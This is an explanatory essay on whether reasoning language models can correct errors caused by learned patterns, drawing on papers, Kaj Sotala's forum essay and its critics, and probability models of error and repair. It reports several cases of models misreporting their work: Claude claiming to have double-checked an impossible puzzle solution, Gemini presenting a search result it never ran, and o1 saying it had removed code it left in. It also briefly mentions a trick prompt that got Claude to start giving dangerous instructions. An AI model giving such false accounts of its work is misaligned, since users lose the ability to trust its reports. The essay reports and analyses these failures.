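# Reasoning as error correction in language models: whether self-correction overcomes learned wrong patterns

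## What it means for a model to correct a learned mistake

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers questions by applying regularities it learned from an enormous body of writing. Most of these regularities work well. Some are false, and others hold in general but do not fit the case at hand. For example, a model may give the answer to a famous riddle when the question only resembles that riddle. Here, a *learned pattern* means any regular way of responding that a model acquired in training and that features of the input trigger.

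Since 2024, AI companies have released models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These models sometimes write "wait" partway through a solution and start again from an earlier point. This behavior has encouraged the argument that a model that reasons at length can notice when a learned pattern has led to an error and replace the pattern with a correct one, especially if it has learned good reasoning strategies. *Self-correction* means a model's repair of its own error without outside feedback. The evidence on it looks contradictory at first, partly because researchers have used the same term while measuring different things.

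### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the probability of a text of *n* tokens:

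p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model's output becomes part of its input, so once it writes a wrong digit, every later token depends on that digit. The model cannot erase the digit and can only correct it in later text. Self-correction is possible because the earlier steps remain in the text, where the model can check them.

A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of one of the company's Claude models and found that, when writing a rhyming couplet, the model chose a rhyme word before it began the second line. The paper also describes a case in which a trick prompt had led the model to start giving dangerous instructions. Internal features that favour grammar and consistency pushed the model to finish its sentence, and it refused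 only when it began a new one. A model can therefore detect a problem some time before it corrects its text.

### How training shapes the model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. This favours whatever usually follows, such as the well-known answer to a well-known riddle. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many cases in which models stick to a learned pattern after the context has shifted, and reports that some researchers attribute this to the training objective.

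Later stages adjust the weights further. The one that matters most here is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a simple program scores the results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did it. For each question their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts. The program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave a further reward for keeping to a set format. It did not judge the reasoning. Each attempt *i* then received an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of its group:

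Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question about how to get it right. This kind of training therefore gives no signal against an error that the model repeats on every attempt, until some attempt happens to avoid it.

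The method worked well where attempts differed. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it examples of either.

### Reasoning traces

A model's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then had to explain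 away sugar being white. A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them and chose the coffee bean. Its wrong guesses did no harm because it had not yet committed to any of them.

A trace may often record how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't always. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but it had actually computed the sum along two parallel paths, one estimating its rough size and the other finding its last digit. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 essay, describes an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. The word "wait" in a trace is therefore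 weak evidence that the model corrected a mistake. Better evidence is a wrong answer that becomes right when the model reasons but stays wrong when experimenters remove the reasoning.

### Slips and systematic errors

In the first of two invented examples, a model adds 4,768 and 2,857 column by column. In the hundreds column, it adds 7 and 8 but omits the 1 carried from the tens, so it gets 7,525 instead of 7,625. Asked again, it gets the sum right. This is a *slip*, an error that the model would usually not repeat if it tried the step again.

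In the second, a farmer with a goat wants to cross a river in as few trips as possible, using a boat that holds them both. One crossing is enough, but the model answers that it takes seven, with the farmer rowing the goat over, coming back alone, fetching the wolf, and so on. That is the solution to an old puzzle in which the farmer also has a wolf and a cabbage, and the boat has room for only one of the three at a time. The words "farmer", "goat" and "boat" have triggered a learned pattern, and the model tends to repeat the mistake because the same words will be there on the next try. This kind of mistake is called a *systematic error*. The example is made up, but researchers have measured such failures on altered versions of familiar puzzles.

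A single mistake is not enough to tell a slip from a systematic error. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces a large proportion of models' mistakes in long addition to two regular faults. The model either misaligns the digits or misjudges a carry at the boundary, carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. These mistakes arise partly because a model that writes the sum outright must start on the left, before it has worked out the carries, whereas people add from right to left. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models tend to get a digit right only if the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry. In 256 + 142 it is not enough, because the tens add up to 9 and the carry into the hundreds therefore depends on the units. A model that repeatedly fails on such sums is making a systematic error, even if each failure looks like a slip.

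The practical test is to ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments and split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give the same wrong answer each time, and variance is the inconsistency between samples. Systematic errors correspond closely to bias and slips to variance, but not exactly. A misapplied pattern that affects half of the samples adds to both bias and variance, and a consistent wrong answer can come from missing knowledge as well as from a misapplied pattern.

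### Why trying again cures only one of them

Suppose the model drops a carry in one run out of five. If it does the sum eleven times and a program takes the majority answer, that answer contains the error only about 1% of the time. Now suppose the model gives the seven-crossing answer, which is wrong, in nine runs out of ten. A single run is right 10% of the time, but the majority of eleven runs is right only about 3 times in 10,000. Voting amplifies the model's tendency, so it makes a wrong answer more likely when the model is usually wrong.

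Hägele and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They sampled 320 answers per question from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Guo and colleagues benefited from the same effect when they took a vote among DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. A theory of self-correction has to account for the errors that remained after the vote.

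Repetition can still help with a systematic error if something can recognise the right answer when it appears. If each run has a 10% chance of producing the one-crossing answer, ten runs will include it about 65% of the time. A *verifier*, meaning anything that judges whether a step or an answer is right, could then pick it out. For code, the verifier might be a set of tests. A model working alone has to judge its own work, and the pattern that produced the mistake may also influence that judgment.

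The central question is whether longer reasoning does more than repetition, and one result gives some reason to doubt it. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy improved. For all but one of the models, variance also made up a slightly smaller share of the remaining error, which means the extra reasoning reduced inconsistent errors proportionally a little more than consistent ones. The effect was small, and their explanation, that larger budgets allow better backtracking, is a conjecture.

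### Detection, localization and repair

Correcting a mistake takes three abilities: *detection*, noticing that something is wrong; *localization*, finding the faulty step; and *repair*, replacing it with a right one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured them separately on school mathematics problems and found that they do not always go together. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. The models are old and the study is small, but the Claude 3 Haiku results show that a model can fix errors it does not recognise, presumably by solving the problem again and happening to get it right.

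The goat puzzle shows why detecting, locating and repairing an error are each harder when the error is systematic. All seven crossings pass a check for whether anything gets eaten, so to detect the error the model must return to the question and find that it mentions no wolf or cabbage. Locating the error is also difficult. The first crossing completes the task, so the first wrong move is the farmer's return. But the underlying mistake was taking the question for the old puzzle, and the trace may contain no sentence that says so. To repair errors, Samanta and colleagues have a model return to the last correct step and write a new continuation, which they observe takes only the abilities that produced the first attempt. This suits an isolated slip such as a dropped carry. In the goat puzzle, though, the model would restart just after the opening line of the famous solution, with the farmer,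 the goat and the boat still in the text, and may make the same mistake again.

A *false alarm* is a revision that turns a correct step or answer into a wrong one. A model that revises indiscriminately will repair many errors but also create new ones, so any evaluation of self-correction has to weigh repairs against false alarms.

### Recovery in one answer and change in the model

Suppose the model corrects its mistake and answers "one crossing". Its weights have not changed. The correction exists only in the text of that conversation, so the same question in a new conversation will trigger the same pattern, and the model will have to overcome it again.

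A lasting change requires new weights, and so more training. Developers do this routinely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists continual fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, among the ways they update models after release. Training that makes right answers more frequent may weaken the wrong pattern, so that the seven-crossing answer no longer comes up. Or it may leave the pattern alone and strengthen the habit of checking, so that the model still starts on seven crossings and then recovers. The final answers look alike in both cases, but an experimenter can tell the two apart by making the model answer at once, without a reasoning trace. If the old mistake comes back, the pattern is still there.

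### A testable form of the question

This question draws heavily on Kaj Sotala's 2025 essay, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. Sotala distinguishes between models that apply a stock pattern where it makes no sense, models that fail to select the right pattern, and models that have no suitable pattern. Self-correction is most likely to work in the first two cases, where the model may have a better pattern that it didn't use.

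An experiment could test self-correction on problems where a model, answering briefly, gives the same wrong answer on most tries because of a learned pattern. The model would then reason at length without outside feedback. The experiment would measure whether it reaches the right answer more often than it would by using the same computation for fresh tries and a vote, and whether it keeps the answers it already had right. It could also test whether a model does better on problems unlike those in its training if developers first train it in *reasoning strategies*, general ways of working such as checking a result or arguing the opposite case. The comparison with fresh tries is necessary because, as Samanta and colleagues note, apparent gains from repeated prompting often reflect only resampling.

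Almost no study meets all of these conditions. Mathematical models show what repair would require, given assumptions about how errors arise. Researchers who ask a model to review a finished answer can measure error detection and false alarms. Those who plant an error midway through a reasoning trace know exactly where it is, but the model did not make that error itself. Training experiments can show whether models learn to correct errors. The most direct test is to train a wrong pattern into a model deliberately and then let it reason, because this is the only design in which the experimenter knows for certain which pattern the model has to overcome. Observing models in practice shows how often they recover from errors, but seldom whether those errors were slips or systematic.

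## The argument from observed failures, and its critics

In April 2025 Kaj Sotala posted *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate advanced AI. Sotala had used language models for puzzles, coaching and fiction, and had collected cases where they failed at things an elementary school child could often do. Sotala concluded that the models had trouble generalising from their training and that reasoning models would probably have the same trouble, but later largely gave up the claim about reasoning models in the essay's comments. The failures had not changed, so the reversal shows how much a conclusion drawn from them depends on the argument connecting the two.

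### The failures

One task was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a board of nine squares. A piece could slide into an empty square beside, above or below it, and the goal was to turn one given arrangement into another in as few moves as possible.

| Start | Target |
|---|---|
| Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

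Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its long reasoning trace that it had double-checked its solution several times, but the solution was impossible. Its seventh move slid the Snake left into the Flower, and the Snake was missing from the next diagram. When Sotala asked about that move, Claude found that the Snake was already on the square it was supposed to reach, and reworded the move without fixing the collision. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at some point. They acknowledged the error when Sotala pointed it out, but Grok 3 did not attempt a new solution.

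GPT-4.5 also gave 30 moves as the minimum. The correct minimum is 15, which equals the total number of steps from the pieces' starting squares to their target squares: 2 for the Sun, 3 for the Leaf, 3 for the Bell, 2 for the Snake, 2 for the Star and 3 for the Flower. Every legal move brings one piece a step closer to its target or takes it a step further away, so the total changes by exactly one. A legal solution therefore takes at least 15 moves, and always an odd number. Since 30 is even, a list of 30 moves must contain an illegal move or a miscount. GPT-4.5 could have rejected its answer on these grounds without finding the specific error.

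Claude did solve the puzzle in another conversation. Sotala first asked how to find the smallest number of moves in general, without showing a board, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When Sotala supplied the board, Claude wrote a program, ran it and found a 15-move solution.

In a simpler failure, Sotala told several models to coach a user, asking exactly one question at a time and keeping each reply to a paragraph. Claude models, and OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o, kept asking several questions at once. Telling the models to stop writing as soon as a reply contained a question mark did not work reliably either.

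In the third case, Sotala discussed with Claude how a child of two or three thinks, then asked for a story with one in it. The child in the story was far too good at reflecting on its own thoughts. In a new conversation, Sotala asked Claude whether the writing suited the intended age, and Claude judged the character to be between four and seven, depending on the scene. When asked to rewrite the narration to suit a younger character, Claude did so easily. Claude evidently knew enough to judge the text and was able to fix it, but didn't apply either ability while writing the first version.

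### The faults behind them

Sotala attributed the unrealistic toddler to a stock pattern that did not fit. Fiction contains many children but very few realistic toddlers, so a request for a new story may trigger the usual way of writing a child, while a request to rewrite an existing passage may not. The coaching failure looks similar, since a typical coach in the training data may well ask several questions in a row.

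The sliding puzzle suggested a different fault, a failure to identify which pattern to apply. The models moved pieces until they reached the target and then called the result minimal, although at least Claude had a better method available. Sotala also suspected a weakness in spatial reasoning, which would explain why the Snake vanished.

Sometimes a model has no suitable pattern. Sotala relays an example from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to remove an outdated function from some code. The model had apparently not seen the newer version of the software in training. Twice it said it had removed the function but returned code that still contained it. When Goertzel pressed it, it suggested a replacement that did not exist.

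### Why Sotala changed position

Sotala at first thought it about 70% likely that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. Sotala argued that a longer chain of reasoning does not help a model that is heading in the wrong direction, and gives it more chances to make errors it has not learned to catch. This differs from the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound with every token, because Sotala was concerned about errors that a model cannot recognise, however few they are.

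One commenter, probably Vladimir Nesov, compared the failures to optical illusions, which are quirks of perception that a careful thinker can work around. The commenter argued that models would need feedback to learn that care, and that long reasoning training was the only stage that could plausibly provide it. The commenter added that reasoning traces had so far reached 30,000 to 70,000 tokens, and that lengthening them should keep improving results up to about a million. The attribution to Nesov rests on a resemblance to Nesov's other comments from around the same time, which discuss the same hardware and models in closely matching terms and name the scaling of reasoning training as a crux.

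Sotala's first reply was sceptical. Extended thinking had made no clear difference to Claude's fiction, and reasoning models seemed to do best in mathematics, code and logic. Then Sotala decided to consider the matter from the opposite angle, and noticed that this was just the sort of general-purpose thought that a developer could train a model to have. By the end of the comment the 70% had become 30% at most. The reasoning behind the new figure runs roughly as follows:

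1. When someone points out a fault, a model can often repair it, so it must already have a better pattern.
2. What it lacked was a prompt to look for the fault, which in these cases came from the user.
3. A general question, such as whether anything in the text is unrealistic, strange or at odds with what came before, could serve as that prompt without anyone knowing the fault in advance.
4. Developers can train a model to ask itself this question routinely, perhaps with several copies checking different instructions or different parts of a long conversation.
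5. Further training on the corrected results could build the fix into the model, so that it gets such cases right the first time.

Sotala revised the estimate because of an argument about what training could do, without running a new test. Each step of that argument needs its own evidence.

### How well the steps hold

Models often repair a fault after an objection, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they have a better pattern, because a model that gives way to every objection will seem to recognise all its faults. Sotala found that Claude would call a character's behaviour unrealistic or very realistic depending on which answer the question invited. To separate recognition from compliance, an experimenter would have to object to sound passages as well and count how often the model "corrects" those. This doubt applies less to the toddler case than to the others, because Sotala's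 question in the new conversation gave the intended age without claiming that the text had missed it.

That question still told Claude what to examine. Sotala's question about move seven did too, but Claude found one contradiction and missed the collision. A model that asks itself only whether anything is strange has to find the relevant detail among hundreds. It may also flag details that were right, such as a precocious child, which may be exactly what the author wants. Sotala saw this difficulty and suggested that the model first establish how much realism the user wants.

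The general question also rests on the assumption that the check does not share the fault. Claude's assurances in the sliding puzzle show that a model's claim to have checked its work can be unreliable. A later comment under Sotala's essay describes an error in the checking itself. A user asked Claude Opus 4 whether a coach's messages kept to a limit of ten sentences, and Claude repeatedly reported that messages of fewer than ten sentences broke the rule. The check of the toddler story was partly protected from a shared fault because Claude judged the story in a fresh conversation, without the request to write it and so perhaps without the features that had triggered the wrong pattern. A model that checks itself within a single trace still has the original request in its context.

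Training the habit requires some way to reward it. A program can check the coaching rule by counting question marks, but no program can tell whether a toddler's inner life is believable. A second model used as a judge would have learned patterns of its own. Sotala's original essay predicted that reasoning models would improve mostly where answers are easy to test. The revised argument depends on a habit learned on such problems carrying over to others. Sotala gave a reason to think this could happen but no example of it happening.

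Sotala had said from the start that developers could easily train away any particular failure. The doubt was about failures that nobody had trained on, and training on corrected results helps with those only if the habit of checking is general. Such training would also build false alarms into the model unless the bad corrections were removed first.

Even if every step holds, the argument applies to the first two faults and barely to the third. A good check might have led o1 to detect that the outdated function was still in Goertzel's code, and it would have been somewhat useful for o1 to admit the failure. But o1 had apparently not learned the new function's name, so it could not have reliably produced the name by questioning its own answer and would have had to look it up. Puzzles are less clear-cut, because a model might build a missing method from simpler ones it already has. The stronger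 sceptics disagree with Sotala's revised view about whether language models can do this.

### Templates

Thane Ruthenis, whom Sotala quotes at length, argues that a person builds a detailed model of the actual problem from the bottom up, while a language model retrieves the closest stored match, a *template*, fills in some details and solves that instead. In this view, progress in AI has meant more templates, closer matches and richer details. Ruthenis compares this to covering an irregular shape with paper cut-outs instead of colouring it in. Enough cut-outs can match the shape as closely as one likes, but each more complicated shape requires a much larger collection.

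On this account, longer reasoning helps because it lets the model explore the problem and find a template that fits better. In the invented goat puzzle of the previous section, a model might drop the famous river crossing in favour of a simple question about how many people fit in a boat. Ruthenis argues that the model would still be choosing among templates it had already learned. Self-correction would therefore work whenever a better template existed, and fail on problems that were new enough.

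Ruthenis used this in *A Bear Case* to forecast that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in fixed settings, but that the gains would not extend much beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. Ruthenis also expected that longer reasoning would not lead to mathematics being solved, and the passage that Sotala quotes suggests that the template method might level off at about the ability of GPT-4. The guess about GPT-4 has failed, and the one about mathematics looks much weaker than it did. In May 2026, as Quanta Magazine reports, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. This was a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. But answers in mathematics are comparatively easy to verify, so the result does not contradict the main forecast.

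The template account is hard to test because nobody can measure how far a problem lies from a model's training data. One of Sotala's commenters, who had spent months on the question, knew of no principled way to do it for a model trained on a large share of human writing. Without such a measure, a sceptic can attribute any success to a nearby template and any failure to the lack of one. Templates and reasoning may also be compatible. Sotala quotes a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models trained on logic puzzles memorised them and struggled with slight variations, yet also became better at puzzles they had not seen.

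### Missing metacognitive skills

Seth Herd, who has worked on the neuroscience of decision-making, explains the same failures differently in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, posted in February 2026. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Knowing how to add is a cognitive skill, and regularly remembering to check a sum when it matters is a metacognitive one. Others include checking one's progress on a complicated question and making the best case against a conclusion one likes. Herd suspects that people have a great many such skills and overlook them because practice has made them automatic.

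This would also explain why models lack them. Every sentence a model trains on shows grammar, but fewer show reasoning, and hardly any show how people manage their reasoning, because people seldom write that down. Reinforcement learning may mainly select among skills that a model learned in pre-training, in which case it would have few such skills to select. Herd finds support in a comparison of human and model reasoning by Kargupta and colleagues, and in research showing that a simple classifier can partly predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that have no answer, provides further evidence. Reasoning models often did worse on it than ordinary ones, and in several cases a model expressed uncertainty in its trace and then gave a confident answer. Such a model detected a problem but failed to act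 on it, as Sotala's argument also supposes.

Herd is therefore more hopeful than Ruthenis and expects fairly simple changes to training, or to the software around a model, to close much of the gap. Herd also sees a benefit for *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. A model that reviewed its planned actions might drop those it would not endorse on reflection, which would make its behaviour steadier. It might also flatter its users less and produce less work that looks plausible but is faulty. Herd considers such work a serious danger if developers come to rely on models for alignment research. The same skills would make models more capable, and Herd acknowledges that this could bring self-improving systems sooner.

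Herd's account of error-catching makes a limit of the alignment argument easy to see. A model reviewing its own action compares it with standards that it also learned in training, so the review can catch an action that departs from those standards. If the standards are bad, a model that is better at catching such departures will follow bad standards more consistently.

### Approximate retrieval, and a reply from OpenAI

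Subbarao Kambhampati questions whether a model that writes out a check of its work is actually checking it. He told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the words of a trace add text to the model's context that makes a good answer more likely to come next, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. They do not record a line of thought. Related words may help, but their meaning hardly matters. Kambhampati also doubts that a model would describe its steps before solving a problem, because the way models are trained makes that harder than guessing the solution.

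If he is right, a model whose reasoning includes the question "Is anything strange here?" may well give a better answer without detecting anything strange, because the question changes what the model retrieves. The swapped-trace experiments from his group fit this view. The view also offers an explanation of why models keep improving at code and mathematics. Developers can check the results there and reward the steps that led to them, so a model can learn what successful work looks like without learning the general procedure. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but it becomes important on problems unlike any in training, where a procedure for finding errors might still work and there would be little relevant material to retrieve.

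Kambhampati thinks Apple researchers exposed the limits of this kind of learning in 2025, when they reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on classic puzzles. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI critic Gary Marcus names the Tower of Hanoi as one of those puzzles and notes that Kambhampati had found the same kind of problem in o1. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, calls Apple's results wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than qualifying each success with a theory of its causes.

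Bubeck has a strong case on performance. A proof that no mathematician had found is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat stored solutions, and even Kambhampati does not dispute that reasoning models can work. Bubeck's case on mechanism is weaker. He says the model reasons like a human and cites the chain of thought that OpenAI published with the unit distance proof. But this was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so it cannot show how often the original reasoning went wrong, or how the model recovered when it did.

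### Later models, and the limits of anecdote

Several readers of Sotala's essay tried the sliding puzzle on other models. OpenAI's o1, which was already available when the essay appeared, solved it by writing and running a breadth-first search, a program that examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds the target. OpenAI's o3 did the same. o4-mini-high answered 15 on its first attempt and listed valid moves on request, possibly by the same means, but it did not find the short argument from distances. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the search in detail but never ran it, and reported a minimum of 23 moves as if it had run it.

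These results bear mainly on the second fault Sotala identified. o1 and o3 chose the right method without the hint that Claude had needed. Neither run shows a model abandoning a wrong pattern, since neither model is reported to have given a wrong answer first, and the program did the searching. Gemini also chose the right method but then made up its result, which better selection of patterns would not have prevented.

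Tic-tac-toe comes closer to testing reasoning itself. Sotala's essay includes another person's account of repeatedly beating o1 with the same strategy in one conversation, while o1 tried changes seemingly at random. In August 2025 a commenter reported that GPT-5 still lost in the usual way when it answered directly, but the version that reasons first blocked the trap and won. We would expect this difference if reasoning overcomes a bad pattern, but the evidence is only a game or two.

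Anecdotes like these can refute a sweeping claim. A single case where a reasoning model says it is double-checking several times and still gives an impossible solution is enough to show that it can approve its own mistake. Anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, because people remember and share the odd cases. It is also a guess which learned pattern caused a failure. When Claude had two federal agents pose as safety inspectors for no good reason, it later explained that it had got caught up in undercover clichés, and Sotala rightly gave that explanation little weight.

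One commenter solved the sliding puzzle using only typed text, with no pictures and no copying and pasting, and made mistakes much like those of the models, such as moving a piece into an occupied square, forgetting an earlier move and confusing the current board with the target. The commenter noticed these errors, retyped the board and reached a 15-move solution with 80% confidence. Working only in text seems to produce such errors in people as well, and the models' clearer weakness was failing to catch them. However, the commenter had the advantage of seeing the board laid out in rows, and also went back to correct typos, including wrong labels.

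Sotala said in advance that later success on these particular tasks would prove nothing, since developers might train on them after reading the essay. A critic in the comments replied that many earlier predictions about the limits of language models had failed within months. Sotala answered that each new model had also shown surprising failures of its own. Both can be true, and collecting more examples will not decide between them. A better test chooses the problems before anyone has seen the answers and varies them in ways that should not matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, take this approach, using natural variations of simple problems to look for failures to generalise.

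## Mathematical models of error and repair

Whether longer reasoning helps depends on how often a language model makes an error at each step, how often it repairs errors, and how often it wrongly changes something that was right. Simple probability calculations show how these rates combine, even when nobody knows their exact values. They also show why repairing most errors may not be enough if the model never repairs a few kinds.

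### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun argues that long answers are bound to fail because errors compound. Suppose a model makes an error with probability *e* at every step, and nothing it writes later can undo one. The chance that a chain of *n* steps contains no error is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of e = 1% per step, the chance of success is about 13% for n = 200 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun made this argument in a 2022 paper and in a March 2023 slide deck, where he called language models of this kind "doomed". Halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage with the same chance of success, so on this view better training only postpones failure.

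The same formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e). For s = 50%, a per-step error rate of 1% gives 69 steps and a rate of 0.1% gives 693, so reducing the error rate by less than one percentage point allows chains ten times as long.

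LeCun's conclusion assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability at every step, and that a model never recovers from an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems satisfy these assumptions.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' errors are independent, using a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They filled the earlier part of the conversation with wrong totals at a chosen rate. Ordinary models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the conversation contained more errors, so their errors were not independent. This dependence makes recovery harder, but it does not change the chance of an error-free chain because it begins only after the first error. Qwen3 models that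 reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. Their traces did not refer back to the earlier totals, so the models seem to have ignored the errors rather than repaired them.

The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these carry most of the risk. If *m* of the *n* tokens are of this kind, the chance of an error-free text is

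(1 − e_key)ᵐ · (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not by itself make an error-free text more likely. If all the risk falls on 18 of 200 tokens and the average error rate is still 1%, each of the 18 must fail about 11% of the time, and the chance of an error-free text is about 12%. The predicted improvement depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework a synthesis and have not fitted it to data.

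The most direct reply is that a model can recover from its errors. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text grows. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute this point to the writer Gwern. Another commenter, Razied, accepted it for factual errors but thought a deeper problem remained, because text that a model generates drifts away from the human writing it learned from, and its training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on such text. The post's author replied that a text can be improbable as a whole and still make sense, provided each step follows sensibly from what came before.

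A single successful revision refutes the claim that errors are never undone. It also shows that a trace can contain an error and still end with the right answer. LeCun's formula gives the chance that a trace never contains an error, but users usually want to know whether the final answer is right.

### Adding repair

Miranda proposes an alternative with two states, on track and off track. Here, a chain is on track if it contains no unrepaired error. At each step, an on-track chain goes off track with probability *e*, and an off-track chain returns with probability *r*. If *q* is the chance of being on track now, the chance after one more step is

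q′ = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)r

The first term covers chains that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers those that returned. The chance stops changing when as many chains leave the track as return to it, which means qe = (1 − q)r. Solving for *q* gives

q = r / (e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 20%, a chain stays on track for an average of 100 steps and then takes an average of 5 steps to return, so it is on track for 100 of every 105 steps, or about 95%. If r is only 1%, returning also takes an average of 100 steps, and the chain is on track for 50% of steps.

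With repair, the length of the chain matters much less. The gap between the chance of being on track and its long-run value is multiplied by 1 − e − r at every step. With r = 20%, the gap almost disappears within 20 steps. Even with r = 1%, the chance of being on track after 200 steps is 51%, compared with 13% without repair. Any constant repair rate above zero prevents the collapse that LeCun predicted, though a low rate can still leave the model wrong half the time.

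The repair rate *r* is usually modeled as *d* × *g*, where *d* is the chance of detecting an error at each step and *g* is the chance of replacing it correctly once detected. A model that detects 40% of its errors at each step and replaces half of those correctly has a repair rate of 20%. If detection drops to 2% and *g* stays the same, the repair rate drops to 1%, because the model can't fix errors it doesn't detect. Localization is part of *g*, since a model that mislocates an error will seldom find the right replacement.

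This product omits errors that a model fixes without recognising them, which a complete repair rate would include. Li's tests suggested that a model can fix such errors by solving the problem again.

### The cost of false alarms

If false alarms push an on-track chain off track with probability *f* per step, the long-run chance becomes approximately

q = r / (e + f + r)

With e = 1%, r = 20% and f = 5%, the chain's accuracy falls from 95% to about 77%, and checking now causes most of its errors.

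Better repair can hardly make up for false alarms. Even if the model repaired every error one step after making it, a 5% false alarm rate would hold its long-run chance of being on track at 94%. Prompting the model to check more carefully can therefore do harm. Suppose such a prompt doubles the repair rate from 20% to 40% but raises false alarms from zero to 5%. The long-run chance of being on track then falls from 95% to 87%.

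The fraction of time a chain is on track depends on the ratio of the repair rate, *r*, to the combined rate of new errors and false alarms, *e + f*. This ratio must be 19 for the chain to be on track 95% of the time.

### The ceiling from systematic errors

These calculations assume every error has the same chance of repair, which is much more realistic for slips than for systematic errors. In the goat puzzle, for instance, the pattern that produced the wrong answer may also cause errors in the check.

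*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) draws on an argument from neuroscience that the signal that selects an answer cannot also mark it as wrong, because that signal is by definition strongest for the selected answer. Detecting an error therefore requires a second signal. The paper reports finding one inside language models and shows that it predicts which errors a model can correct. This makes self-correction possible in principle, but the second signal also comes from training and may share the fault that produced the wrong answer.

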